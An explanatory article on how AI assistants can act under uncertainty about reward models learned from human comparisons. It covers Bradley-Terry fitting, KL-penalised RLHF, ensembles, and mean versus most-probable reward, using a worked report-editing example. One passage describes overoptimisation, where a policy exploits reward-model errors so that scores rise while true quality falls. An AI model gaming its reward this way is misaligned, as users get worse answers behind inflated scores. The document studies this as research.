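# Acting under uncertainty about reward models and human replies

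## What does it mean to be uncertain about a reward model?

Much of what AI assistants learn about people's preferences comes from comparisons, in which raters read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these picks to fit a *reward model* (sometimes called a preference model), a function whose score for a response predicts how much people will prefer it. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

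A finite set of comparisons never completely determines the scores, because many reward models fit it. Models that rank every pair in the data the same way can still give a new answer very different scores. An assistant can act on one of these models as if it were true, or act on all of them, weighting each by its probability. The two approaches sometimes lead to the same answer and sometimes to entirely different ones. Choosing between them is harder when the person can write back, because the assistant then has to predict a reply as well as a preference.

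### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset that records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries over the outputs of 21 language models. Someone asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer. A pairwise dataset records only which answer the person preferred, not how much better it was.

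The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such picks into numbers. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. In practice, r is a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A score of 8 means nothing on its own because the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction.

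Real people don't always choose this way. Under the formula, if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must usually beat c, but people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, with enough data, the fit converges on the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. The closest model is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that nobody compared therefore have no effect on the fit, and the scores of unfamiliar answers depend on how the network happens to generalise.

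### From scores to behaviour

The assistant's *policy* is its rule for responding: for each request x, a probability for every possible response y. In the standard second stage of RLHF, developers adjust the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same assistant before this stage of training. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard against it learns to exploit its errors. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

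The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the score. If the reference policy would give two answers equally often and one scores one point higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. At a low β, a one-point error in the reward model therefore almost entirely determines which of the two answers the user sees.

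### One reward model or a distribution

The fitted scores alone don't indicate how large such errors might be. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, pointed out that several settings of a model's parameters usually make similar predictions on the training data but may disagree on new inputs. They also noted that earlier work on language models had learned only one setting.

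Suppose that in every comparison of edited reports, the winning edit was both shorter and plainer. A reward model that favors short edits and one that favors plain language would fit this dataset equally well, but they would score a short edit full of jargon differently. A few new comparisons between short edits full of jargon and long, plain ones would show which model is right, while training longer on the old comparisons would not.

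Call the unknown *preferences* θ: the quantity that fixes what the person wants, and so which reward function is the true one. Bayes' rule converts the comparisons D into probabilities for the possible values of θ:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)).

Here p(θ) is the *prior*, the probabilities before any evidence, and the product runs over all comparisons. The result is the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence so far. In the example above, the length model and the plain-language model would keep the relative odds the prior gave them, since the data favour neither. A *point estimate* replaces the posterior with a single reward model, such as the best-fitting or the most probable one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, observes that standard RLHF uses a point estimate.

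Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. One method freezes the language model and treats only a final linear layer as uncertain. It fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on the layer's most probable parameters, with a width that depends on how sharply the probability falls around them. Each response's score then has an error bar, which is wide when the response has features that seldom differed between the compared responses.

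The more common method is to train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds or their data. Gleave and Irving started each member from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer. For each member, they counted each comparison either twice or not at all, at random with equal probability. The average of the members' scores for a response is its *mean reward*, and the spread of the scores is an estimate of the uncertainty. The ensemble is only a rough sample from the posterior, since members that start from the same model may share mistakes.

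The idea of keeping a probability distribution over what someone wants predates language models. In 2003, Boutilier described agents that choose for a user by averaging over a distribution of possible utility functions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derived a distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions and returned its average as the expert's reward. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim objected in 2011 that the best policy for this average can contradict the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treated even a designer's hand-written reward function as only evidence of what the designer meant. In assistance games, a machine works for a person and only the person knows the goal, so the machine is uncertain about the goal while they interact.

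### What a split vote can mean

If raters compare answers a and b and pick each one half the time, at least three different situations could explain the result, and they call for different responses from the assistant.

Uncertainty may come from having too few answers. Suppose ten picks split five to five, and every true rate was equally plausible beforehand. Then there is a 95% probability that the share of picks *a* would win in the long run is between about 23% and 77%. If a thousand picks split evenly, the range shrinks to about 47% to 53%. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and that more data could reduce, is called *epistemic*.

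The thousand picks are still split, perhaps because each rater wavers and would answer differently on another day. This noise in a person's answers is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. More data gives a better estimate of the noise but doesn't reduce it. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns all such noise to the act of choosing. As *RewardUQ* explains, the true reward is then a fixed function, and any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that the reward is noisy too, which makes the same disagreement harder to interpret.

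A standard decomposition splits the variance of an answer into an epistemic part, which is the variance of its predicted probability across the posterior, and noise, which is the average variance that remains once θ is known. Suppose the posterior holds two equally likely reward models, one predicting that option a wins with 90% probability and the other with 10%. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is noise. If both models predict 50%, the total is still 0.25, but all of it is noise. The average predicted probability is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

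Or perhaps no rater wavers, and half firmly prefer option a while the other half firmly prefer option b. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous one-off choices cannot distinguish this divided population from one in which every rater wavers, however many choices are collected. Such choices also cannot rule out a population of indifferent raters whom the questionnaire forces to choose.

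Asking the same person the same question twice helps distinguish wavering from lasting disagreement. Two different people disagree half the time in both the wavering and the divided populations. Two answers from one person also disagree half the time among waverers, but never in the divided population. The disagreement rate between people minus the rate within one person is exactly half of the paper's measure of lasting disagreement. Repeating the question does not reveal forced ties, because an indifferent person chooses at random each time. The questionnaire needs a "no preference" option to detect those. The proof also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the kind of person answering. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are.

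A less obvious problem with fitting one reward model to a divided population is that it can harm a minority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

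Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from seeing other content, and 20% gain 10 from seeing the grant information. Averaged over all users, the other content is worth 0.8 and the grant information is worth 2. But if every user picks whatever suits them better, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted model ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, the fitted scores rank options by their average chance of winning a comparison, a voting rule known as the Borda count, which ignores how much each person cares.

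An assistant with one user needs to know which half of the population that user belongs to, not how to reconcile the two halves. This is a gap in its knowledge that a well-chosen question could close. θ now stands for this one person's preferences, and the split in the population becomes the prior for θ.

### Choosing a message when θ is unknown

The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise *expected utility*. Write U(a, θ) for how much a person with preferences θ values the result of action a. Then

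EU(a) = Σ_θ p(θ | D) · U(a, θ).

An action's expected value is the sum of its values under each possible θ, weighted by the probability of that θ. With a point estimate, the sum has only one term.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that acts, receives an observation, and acts again, with each action depending on the whole history so far. In a conversation, the assistant's action is a message, the observation is the person's reply, and the history is the *transcript*, the full sequence of messages from both sides. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods instead treat every prompt as independent, so the interaction ends with the response that gets the score. That is reasonable for a question about the South African president, but it fits badly when the assistant's best move is to ask something, because its question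 has little value until the person answers.

A small case contains most of the difficulties. A user uploads a document and writes "shorten my report". On the evidence so far, the assistant gives probability 0.6 to the user wanting a light trim and 0.4 to their wanting a one-page summary. It can make one of three edits, with these values for the user:

| Edit | User wants a light trim (0.6) | User wants a one-page summary (0.4) |
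|---|---|---|
| Light trim | 10 | 0 |
| One-page summary | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate cut | 7 | 7 |

The assistant can also ask which the user wants before editing anything. Asking subtracts 1 from the value of whatever edit follows, to account for the user's time and patience. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are a posterior over θ, which here has only two possible values. They might reflect how earlier users' preferences split, or a small record of this user's own habits. A point estimate at the most probable θ would use only the first column of the table.

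For the three edits, θ is the only unknown, and the table contains everything the expected-utility formula needs. Asking has no row because its value depends on what the user does next. The user might write "one page, please", write "just make it shorter", from which the assistant would learn little, or close the window. A user who wants a summary is much more likely to write "one page" than a user who wants a trim. The assistant therefore needs a *reply model*, a prediction of what the user will say next given the conversation and θ, and that prediction can also be wrong. To value a message that invites a reply, the assistant has to average over what the user might want and, for each possibility, over how the user might respond.

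## When does averaging over reward models change the choice?

Suppose the assistant has to edit the report straight away, without being able to ask the user anything. It then has to average only over what the user might want. Under a few conditions, this is equivalent to acting on a single reward model, the average of all the candidates. That average can lead to a different edit than the candidate that best fits the data would.

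### The average is itself a reward model

If the assistant knew θ, its policy π would earn an expected score of Σ_y π(y | x) · r_θ(x, y) on a request x. Since it doesn't know θ, it weights these scores by the posterior:

Σ_θ p(θ | D) Σ_y π(y | x) · r_θ(x, y)
= Σ_y π(y | x) · [Σ_θ p(θ | D) · r_θ(x, y)]
= Σ_y π(y | x) · r̄(x, y).

The derivation only swaps the order of two sums. This works because π(y | x) is the same for every θ, since an assistant can't make its answer depend on something it doesn't know. The expression in square brackets is the mean reward, r̄, which assigns a number to a request and a response, just as any reward model does. Every policy has the same expected utility under the full posterior as under r̄ alone, so the same policy is best in both cases.

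In the editing example, the mean rewards are 6 for the light trim, 4 for the one-page summary and 7 for the moderate cut. An assistant that had only these means, and took them as certain, would make the moderate cut, and so would an assistant that had the whole table. An observer couldn't tell from the choice whether 0.6 and 0.4 were the probabilities of two rival hypotheses or the weights that one user puts on two goals.

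Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for tasks with many steps. In their setting an agent moves between states, each state has a reward, and a discount factor γ shrinks the rewards that come later. Fix a policy, and let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under it. If R is the list of rewards, then the list of long-run values V satisfies V = R + γTV, which gives

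V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R.

A policy's values V are linear in the rewards R, so its average V over the possible R equals its V under the average R. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that the distribution over rewards stays fixed while the agent acts.

Their theorem is stated more broadly than this, for the loss relative to an agent that knows the true reward, combined across starting states with any norm. But the argument works only for the plain sum, because the equivalence needs an objective that is linear in reward. For example, suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. The first plan loses a point in both states if the first function is true and nothing otherwise, while the second loses a point in exactly one state whichever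 function is true. The expected sums are equal, but the expected Euclidean length of the loss is 0.71 for the first plan and 1 for the second. If the second plan's losses were slightly smaller, it would score higher on the mean reward, but the first plan would still have the smaller expected Euclidean loss.

### Adding the KL penalty

The RLHF objective subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected score. This penalty doesn't contain θ, so averaging over θ leaves it as it was. What remains is the standard problem with r̄ in place of r, and its solution is

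π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̄(x, y)/β).

The average has to go inside the exponential. Suppose the reference policy makes the three edits equally often and β = 1. A policy trained on the mean reward then makes the moderate cut 71% of the time and the light trim 26%. If developers instead found the best policy for each reward model and mixed the two policies 60 to 40, the mixture would choose the light trim 57% of the time, the summary 38% and the moderate cut only 5%. The formula above amounts to a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies, so an edit that either reward model scores very badly gets little probability.

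Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that averages exp(r/β) across reward models instead of r. They shift the scores so that the highest possible one is zero, then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. The resulting score, β · log E[exp(r/β)], is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises a response's score. In the editing example, the trim gets 9.5, the summary 9.1 and the moderate cut 7, and the policy is exactly the 60–40 mixture. Both rules are Bayesian, but if the score measures how much the user values an edit, expected utility requires averaging the score itself.

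Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted the equivalence in an appendix to their work on reward design: planning in expectation is "equivalent to planning with the mean of that distribution". They saw this as a drawback, because such planning "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Their simulated robot has a reward function that its designer tested only on grass and dirt, and then it encounters lava. The reward functions in its posterior disagree about lava. If their scores for it average out to zero, a robot that maximises the mean reward will take the short route across the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. They therefore chose a cautious rule. "Ignore" slightly overstates the problem, because the mean leaves out how far the candidates disagree but still depends on their probabilities.

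### Most probable, mean or sampled

An assistant could use the posterior over the two kinds of user in at least three ways:

| Rule | Edit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most probable reward model | Light trim | 6 |
| Act on the mean reward | Moderate cut | 7 |
| Sample one reward model and obey it | Light trim (60%) or summary (40%) | 5.2 |

An assistant that acts on the most probable model predicts a value of 10 for its trim but gets 6 on average. Sampling a model does worse, averaging 5.2 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4), because 40% of the time it leads to the summary, which has an expected value of only 4. Sampling makes more sense when the same choice recurs and the assistant sees each result, because it can then learn by trying different options. With a single edit, the assistant has no later choice where it could use what it learned.

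Choosing by the most probable reward model and choosing by mean reward can lead to the same edit. Under both rules, the trim is best when the probability that the user wants a trim is above 0.7, and the summary is best when it is below 0.3. The moderate cut has the highest mean reward only between those values. If the moderate cut were not an option, the two rules would also agree at 0.6.

When the stakes are unequal, averaging can again lead to a different choice from acting on the most probable model. Suppose the moderate cut is unavailable, and a user who wants a summary has a strict one-page limit, so that a light trim scores −10 instead of 0. The trim's mean reward falls to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, below the summary's mean of 4. The trim still scores higher under the most probable model, because the page limit changes only its reward under the other model.

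Under one common approximation to the posterior, averaging over reward models leads to the same choice as using the single most probable one. The approximation treats only the network's final linear layer as uncertain and gives its weights a Gaussian posterior. The score is w · φ(x, y), where φ is the list of features the network computes and w is the layer's weights. Because the score is linear in w and a Gaussian's mean is also its most probable point, the mean reward equals the score under the most probable weights. Averaging therefore changes neither the scores nor the resulting policy, however wide the error bars are, so computing the error bars doesn't help developers who only maximise the mean.

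Outside that special case, Ramachandran and Amir argued for the mean because posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, and the highest peak can be unrepresentative of the rest. They proved that an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell returns the most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards near zero, provided the expert behaves optimally and the learner sees the expert's whole policy. In their comparison on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, policies based on the mean lost substantially less value than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This evidence for the mean is weaker than it looks, because the simulated experts were imperfect and the two methods used different priors, so some of the gain may have come from the prior.

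### Hedging

Neither reward model in the editing example ranks the moderate cut first. The assistant makes that edit only because it doesn't know which user it has.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) retells a case of this kind from Frank Jackson. A doctor's patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely, and the doctor can't gather more evidence. For each condition there is a drug that cures it completely but kills a patient who has the other condition. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. The doctor knows that the third drug is not the best one for her patient, but giving either of the others would be reckless.

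In their next example, the doctor's uncertainty is moral. She has one vial of medicine for two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing. Giving Anne the whole vial produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it to Charlotte produces 100 for Charlotte, and splitting it produces 49 for each. If chimpanzees don't count, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49. If they count fully, the options are worth 50, 100 and 98. The averages are 50, 50 and 73.5, so she should split the vial, which is second best on both views. The mean reward gives a chimpanzee's welfare half the weight of a human's, which is a usable reward function but matches neither of the moral views she is weighing.

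Maximising the mean selects a compromise only when the compromise has the highest average score. If the moderate cut were worth only 5 to each kind of user, the assistant would do better to make the trim. Averaging scores also doesn't mean blending answers. A document that is half trim and half summary might please nobody, in which case both reward models would give it a low score and its average would be low too. The rule also never selects an option if another option scores higher under every reward model that has positive probability, because the other option's average would be higher too.

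Hedging also helps to explain Choi and Kim's complaint, mentioned earlier, that the best policy for the average reward can contradict the expert's own behaviour. Neither kind of user would make the moderate cut if they edited the report themselves. That is a real fault in an assistant whose job is to imitate the user, but an assistant whose job is to serve the user has to accept it when it doesn't know what they want.

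If the assistant knew θ, it could earn 10 from either kind of user, so not knowing θ lowers its expected reward by 3 points. The mean reward doesn't show this loss. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers an agent that can't see its reward and substitutes the value it expects. The substitution preserves the expected utility of every policy but not the *Bayesian regret*, which is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the truth from the start. After the substitution, even that better-informed agent has to judge its actions by the averaged reward, so in the editing example it too would earn 7, and the shortfall would appear to be zero instead of 3.

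### Is the ensemble then pointless?

If the whole posterior reduces to one reward function, there seems to be little reason to keep an ensemble. An ensemble's memory and computing time grow in proportion to its size, and developers could store the average in a single network instead.

Developers can sometimes get an ensemble's average score from a single model without any loss. As Hahami and colleagues note, lightweight ensembles share one frozen network and differ only in the final part that produces the score. If that part is a linear layer, averaging the layers' weights gives exactly the average of their scores and takes only as much computation as running one model. When the members differ throughout, developers can *distil* them by training a new network to reproduce their average score. The copy is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, which matters because RLHF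 pushes the policy towards unfamiliar ones.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. This normally fails for networks trained separately from scratch, but it can work for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because their weights stay close together. Over small distances a network's output is roughly linear in its weights, so the score from the average weights is close to the average of the scores. In tests on summaries from unfamiliar language models, averaging weights and averaging scores had nearly the same accuracy, around 76%.

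Averaging reward models' weights only approximates averaging their scores. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues showed that if a fraction p of training runs learn to use some feature of the text, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the weights gives it p². A feature that 90% of runs learn drops from 0.9 to 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04. When they swapped a quarter of the preference labels in the training data, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score-averaging ensemble did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They offered the p² result as a possible explanation.

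Weight averaging discounts features that only a few runs learned. That helps when those features are noise, as they were by design in this experiment. But if one run in five has learned a feature the user really cares about, weight averaging nearly erases it, whereas the mean reward gives it a fifth of the weight.

A policy trained against the weight-averaged reward model beat a policy trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model rather than by people. Weight averaging also beat ordinary ensembling, but Ramé and colleagues tried only ensembles of two because of cost, so the result is weak evidence about larger ensembles.

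So the objection holds for an assistant that answers once, from fixed evidence, and chooses only by the average. Developers can train the ensemble, extract the mean and discard the members. They still need the ensemble to get the mean, since fitting one network to the comparisons gives only a point estimate. There is some evidence that discarding the members loses little in such settings. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* found in 2024 that the plain mean performed about as well as a cautious score that subtracts a multiple of the members' standard deviation.

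The single network can't learn properly from new evidence. Suppose the assistant finds an old note from the user that is nine times as likely to come from someone who wants summaries as from someone who wants trims. With both reward models, the assistant can raise the probability that the user wants a summary from 0.4 to about 0.86. The mean rewards become 1.4 for the trim, 8.6 for the summary and 7 for the moderate cut, so it should now write the summary. It could not work this out from the old averages of 6, 4 and 7 alone, because many different posteriors have those same averages and the note would change them differently.

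A short forum post by michaelcohen (2019), *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, makes the same distinction. It points out that an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will maximise the weighted average of the candidate goals, however unsure it is. According to the post, the many people who expect an agent that is unsure of its goal to act conservatively until it knows more are thinking of an agent that expects to learn. Rohin Shah agreed in a reply that uncertainty about the goal makes a difference only while there is still something to find out.

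### What the proof assumes

The proof works for any posterior, even a badly mistaken one. The mean reward is a good guide to what the user wants only if the posterior is trustworthy, though: if every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, so does their average. The equivalence itself depends on three assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- The scores share a common scale, so that a point from one reward model is worth as much as a point from another.
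- The assistant is neutral to risk, and treats a certain 7 as no better than an even chance of 14 or 0. There is a further complication when both the outcome of an action and the standard for judging it are uncertain. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, point out that "maximise expected value" then has several possible meanings, depending on how much of the uncertainty each standard takes into account before the averaging. If every standard is itself neutral to risk, they all give the same answer.
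- What happens after the assistant acts doesn't depend on θ. The proof could swap the two sums because the probability of each response was the same for every θ. Once the user can write back this no longer holds, because the reply depends on what they want.

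## Can scores from different reward models be added together?

The case for using the mean reward depends on the assumption that a point from one reward model is worth as much as a point from another. Comparison data don't guarantee this. Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt without scoring either one, so the zero point of each fitted model is partly arbitrary. The value of a point may also differ between models fitted to different people or different kinds of evidence.

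### Constants that comparisons can't fix

Developers could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), for any function c, shifts the scores of all responses to prompt x by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. A reward model could score all answers about South African politics near 50 and all edits of reports near −50 without fitting the data any worse. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the share of a model's score variation that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 to just below 1 without changing the model's pairwise accuracy.

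With a single reward model and a single response, adding a constant that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The constant multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore treats reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent.

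The constants are also harmless in a mean. If each model i has probability p_i and its own constant c_i(x), then

Σ_i p_i · [r_i(x, y) + c_i(x)] = r̄(x, y) + Σ_i p_i · c_i(x),

and the last term is the same for every response to x. But some rules for combining scores use the lowest score or the variance across models, and there the constants don't cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when the models have chosen different constants.

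Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions and an agent that maximises its worst-case score across candidate reward functions. If each function is shifted so that the second action scores zero, the agent will choose the second action unless the first scores higher under every function. Shifting the functions so that the first action scores zero would favour the first action in the same way.

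The same thing happens with the three edits of the report. In each cell below, the first number is the score if the user wants a trim and the second is the score if they want a summary:

| Edit | Original scores | Trim set to zero | Summary set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light trim | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| Moderate cut | 7, 7 | −3, 7 | 7, −3 |
| One-page summary | 0, 10 | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| *Best by minimum* | Moderate cut | Light trim | One-page summary |
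| *Best by mean* | Moderate cut | Moderate cut | Moderate cut |

All three columns predict the same choices between edits, but choosing by the minimum gives a different edit in each. The variance is also unreliable, because it is 0 for the moderate cut in the first column and 24 in the second. Whether that cut looks safe therefore depends on a number that no rater supplied.

### Picking a reference point

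A rule that is sensitive to these constants needs a reference point, something that gets the same score under every model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three with their simulated robot:

- The starting state scores zero under every candidate. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average behaviour from training scores zero, so an unsure robot falls back on what it did in training.
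- Each candidate's scores are shifted by the log of its normalising constant, log ∫ exp(r_i(ξ)) dξ, where ξ ranges over possible paths. A path's score is then the log of the probability that a noisily rational agent with that reward function would take it.

The training average worked best. The researchers suggested this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

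For language models, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each compared pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. They note that models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't need this. *Poolwise* explains that training a model to reproduce a rating, such as 4 out of 5, already penalizes any constant it adds.

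We can also measure each response by how far its score falls below that of the best response under the same model. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this shortfall as the loss when an agent has to plan with a reward function that the data don't uniquely determine. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the shortfall, because the best response's score rises by the same amount. The moderate cut falls short by 3 under both models in every column of the table, while each of the other edits falls short by 10 under one of them.

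### Why conversations bring the constants back

When scores are averaged, the constants cancel only if the assistant is choosing between responses to the same prompt. In a conversation, its message helps determine the next prompt, so different messages can lead to different prompts. If the assistant adds up scores across turns, it also adds up the constants for the prompts that follow from its message.

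Suppose that making the moderate cut immediately scores 7 and ends the conversation. Asking the user a question scores −1 and the edit that follows a clear answer scores 10, for a total of 9, so the assistant should ask. Subtracting 5 from every score in contexts where the user has just answered a question lowers the total for asking to 4, so the assistant should cut immediately. Adding 5 instead raises the total to 14. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well if raters only compared two responses to the same context. Averaging over an ensemble doesn't help, because the mean reward also has an arbitrary constant in each context. Even a constant that is the same in every context distorts the totals, since a bonus of one point per turn rewards longer conversations.

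Raters can avoid the problem by comparing whole conversations that start from the same request. A reward model fitted to these comparisons has to get the difference between the two conversations' total scores right. Only a constant that depends on the opening request still cancels, and the assistant doesn't choose that request.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what comparisons of complete conversations leave undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and Bradley-Terry choice noise. Apart from the rewards of steps that can never occur, the reward is determined up to *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a complete conversation, these additions cancel except for a term for the starting state. The reward for a good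 question may therefore come when the assistant asks it or later, when the answer proves useful, without changing which conversation has the higher total.

An intermediate option is to compare fragments. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared video clips of one to two seconds that generally began in different states. Reward offsets that vary between states don't cancel in such comparisons, so the data constrain them. An offset that is the same at every time step still cancels if the clips are equally long.

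Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give a separate reason for comparing whole conversations. A rater who sees only a clarifying question and a direct answer can't tell which is better without knowing how the user would respond and what the assistant would do next. They trained a teacher agent on preferences between complete dialogues with a simulated student, and it clearly outperformed agents trained turn by turn. The experiment supports planning across turns in general, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing arbitrary constants. Whole-conversation feedback is also sparse, because one judgment covers two entire transcripts and doesn't indicate which message made the difference.

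### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

Even for a single prompt, averaging score gaps and averaging choice probabilities can favour different responses. Suppose three equally probable reward models score two responses, and the first response's score minus the second's is +6, −2 and −2. The mean gap is +0.67, which favours the first response. Converted to probabilities, the same gaps give the first response a 99.8% chance of being chosen under one model and 12% under each of the others. The mean probability is 41%, which favours the second response.

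If a point measures how much the user gains, expected utility is the average of the points, and one large gain can outweigh two small losses. The mean win probability is the right forecast of which response the user would pick, but it mostly ignores how strongly they prefer it. Its practical advantage is that no single model can contribute more than 1 to the sum.

That advantage matters because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. With a lead of 6, the weaker response should win about one comparison in 400, and with a lead of 3.5, about one in 34. If the true lead were 3.5, the mean gap would fall to −0.17 and the second response would win under both averages. Which response the mean gap favors therefore depends on telling these two low rates apart, and rater mistakes could easily hide the difference. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that people answer at random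 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, no lead can produce a win rate above 95%, which makes the largest gaps even harder to estimate.

### Models with different units

Comparisons give some information about the size of a point because people choose inconsistently. Skalse and colleagues showed that if people always picked the better option, even unlimited data would mainly reveal an ordering, and doubling every reward would not change their choices. With Bradley-Terry noise, how often people pick the lower-reward option shows how far apart the two rewards are. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, but it does mean that ensemble members trained on the same comparisons with the same formula share at least a rough unit.

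It may not make sense to add scores from reward models of different people. Two users might gain equally from a light trim, but one chooses carefully and picks it 95% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 73% of the time. The model fitted to the careful user's choices would score the trim 3 points above the alternative, and the distracted user's model would score it 1 point above. Adding these scores would treat the careful user as if they cared three times as much.

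Scores from different reward models are often rescaled before they are combined. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* normalised each ensemble member separately before averaging. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), rescaled its reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, chosen because it kept training stable. Rescaling gives each model a similar influence, but it also exaggerates the differences between scores when a model correctly rates the options as nearly equal.

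Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) first consider an agent that adds up the theories' scores, weighted by its confidence in each theory. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets far too much weight. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and a rule-based ethics have any common unit, so they propose that a theory's influence should depend only on the agent's confidence in it.

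One of their methods, *Nash voting*, gives every theory the same budget of votes to use for or against actions over time, and weights the votes by each theory's probability. Theories can vote tactically by putting all their votes on their favourite action, so an action that is no theory's favourite may never win, even if it is a good compromise. In the editing example, that would rule out the moderate cut.

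Their other method, *variance voting*, subtracts each theory's average score over the available actions and divides by its typical spread. If someone multiplied all the summary model's scores by ten, the plain mean would favor the summary instead of the moderate cut, but variance voting would still favor the moderate cut. This correction is right if the factor of ten was an accident of units, but it discards important information if users who want summaries really do have ten times as much at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman reduce this problem by averaging the spread over many situations, so a theory still has more influence when its stakes are unusually high.

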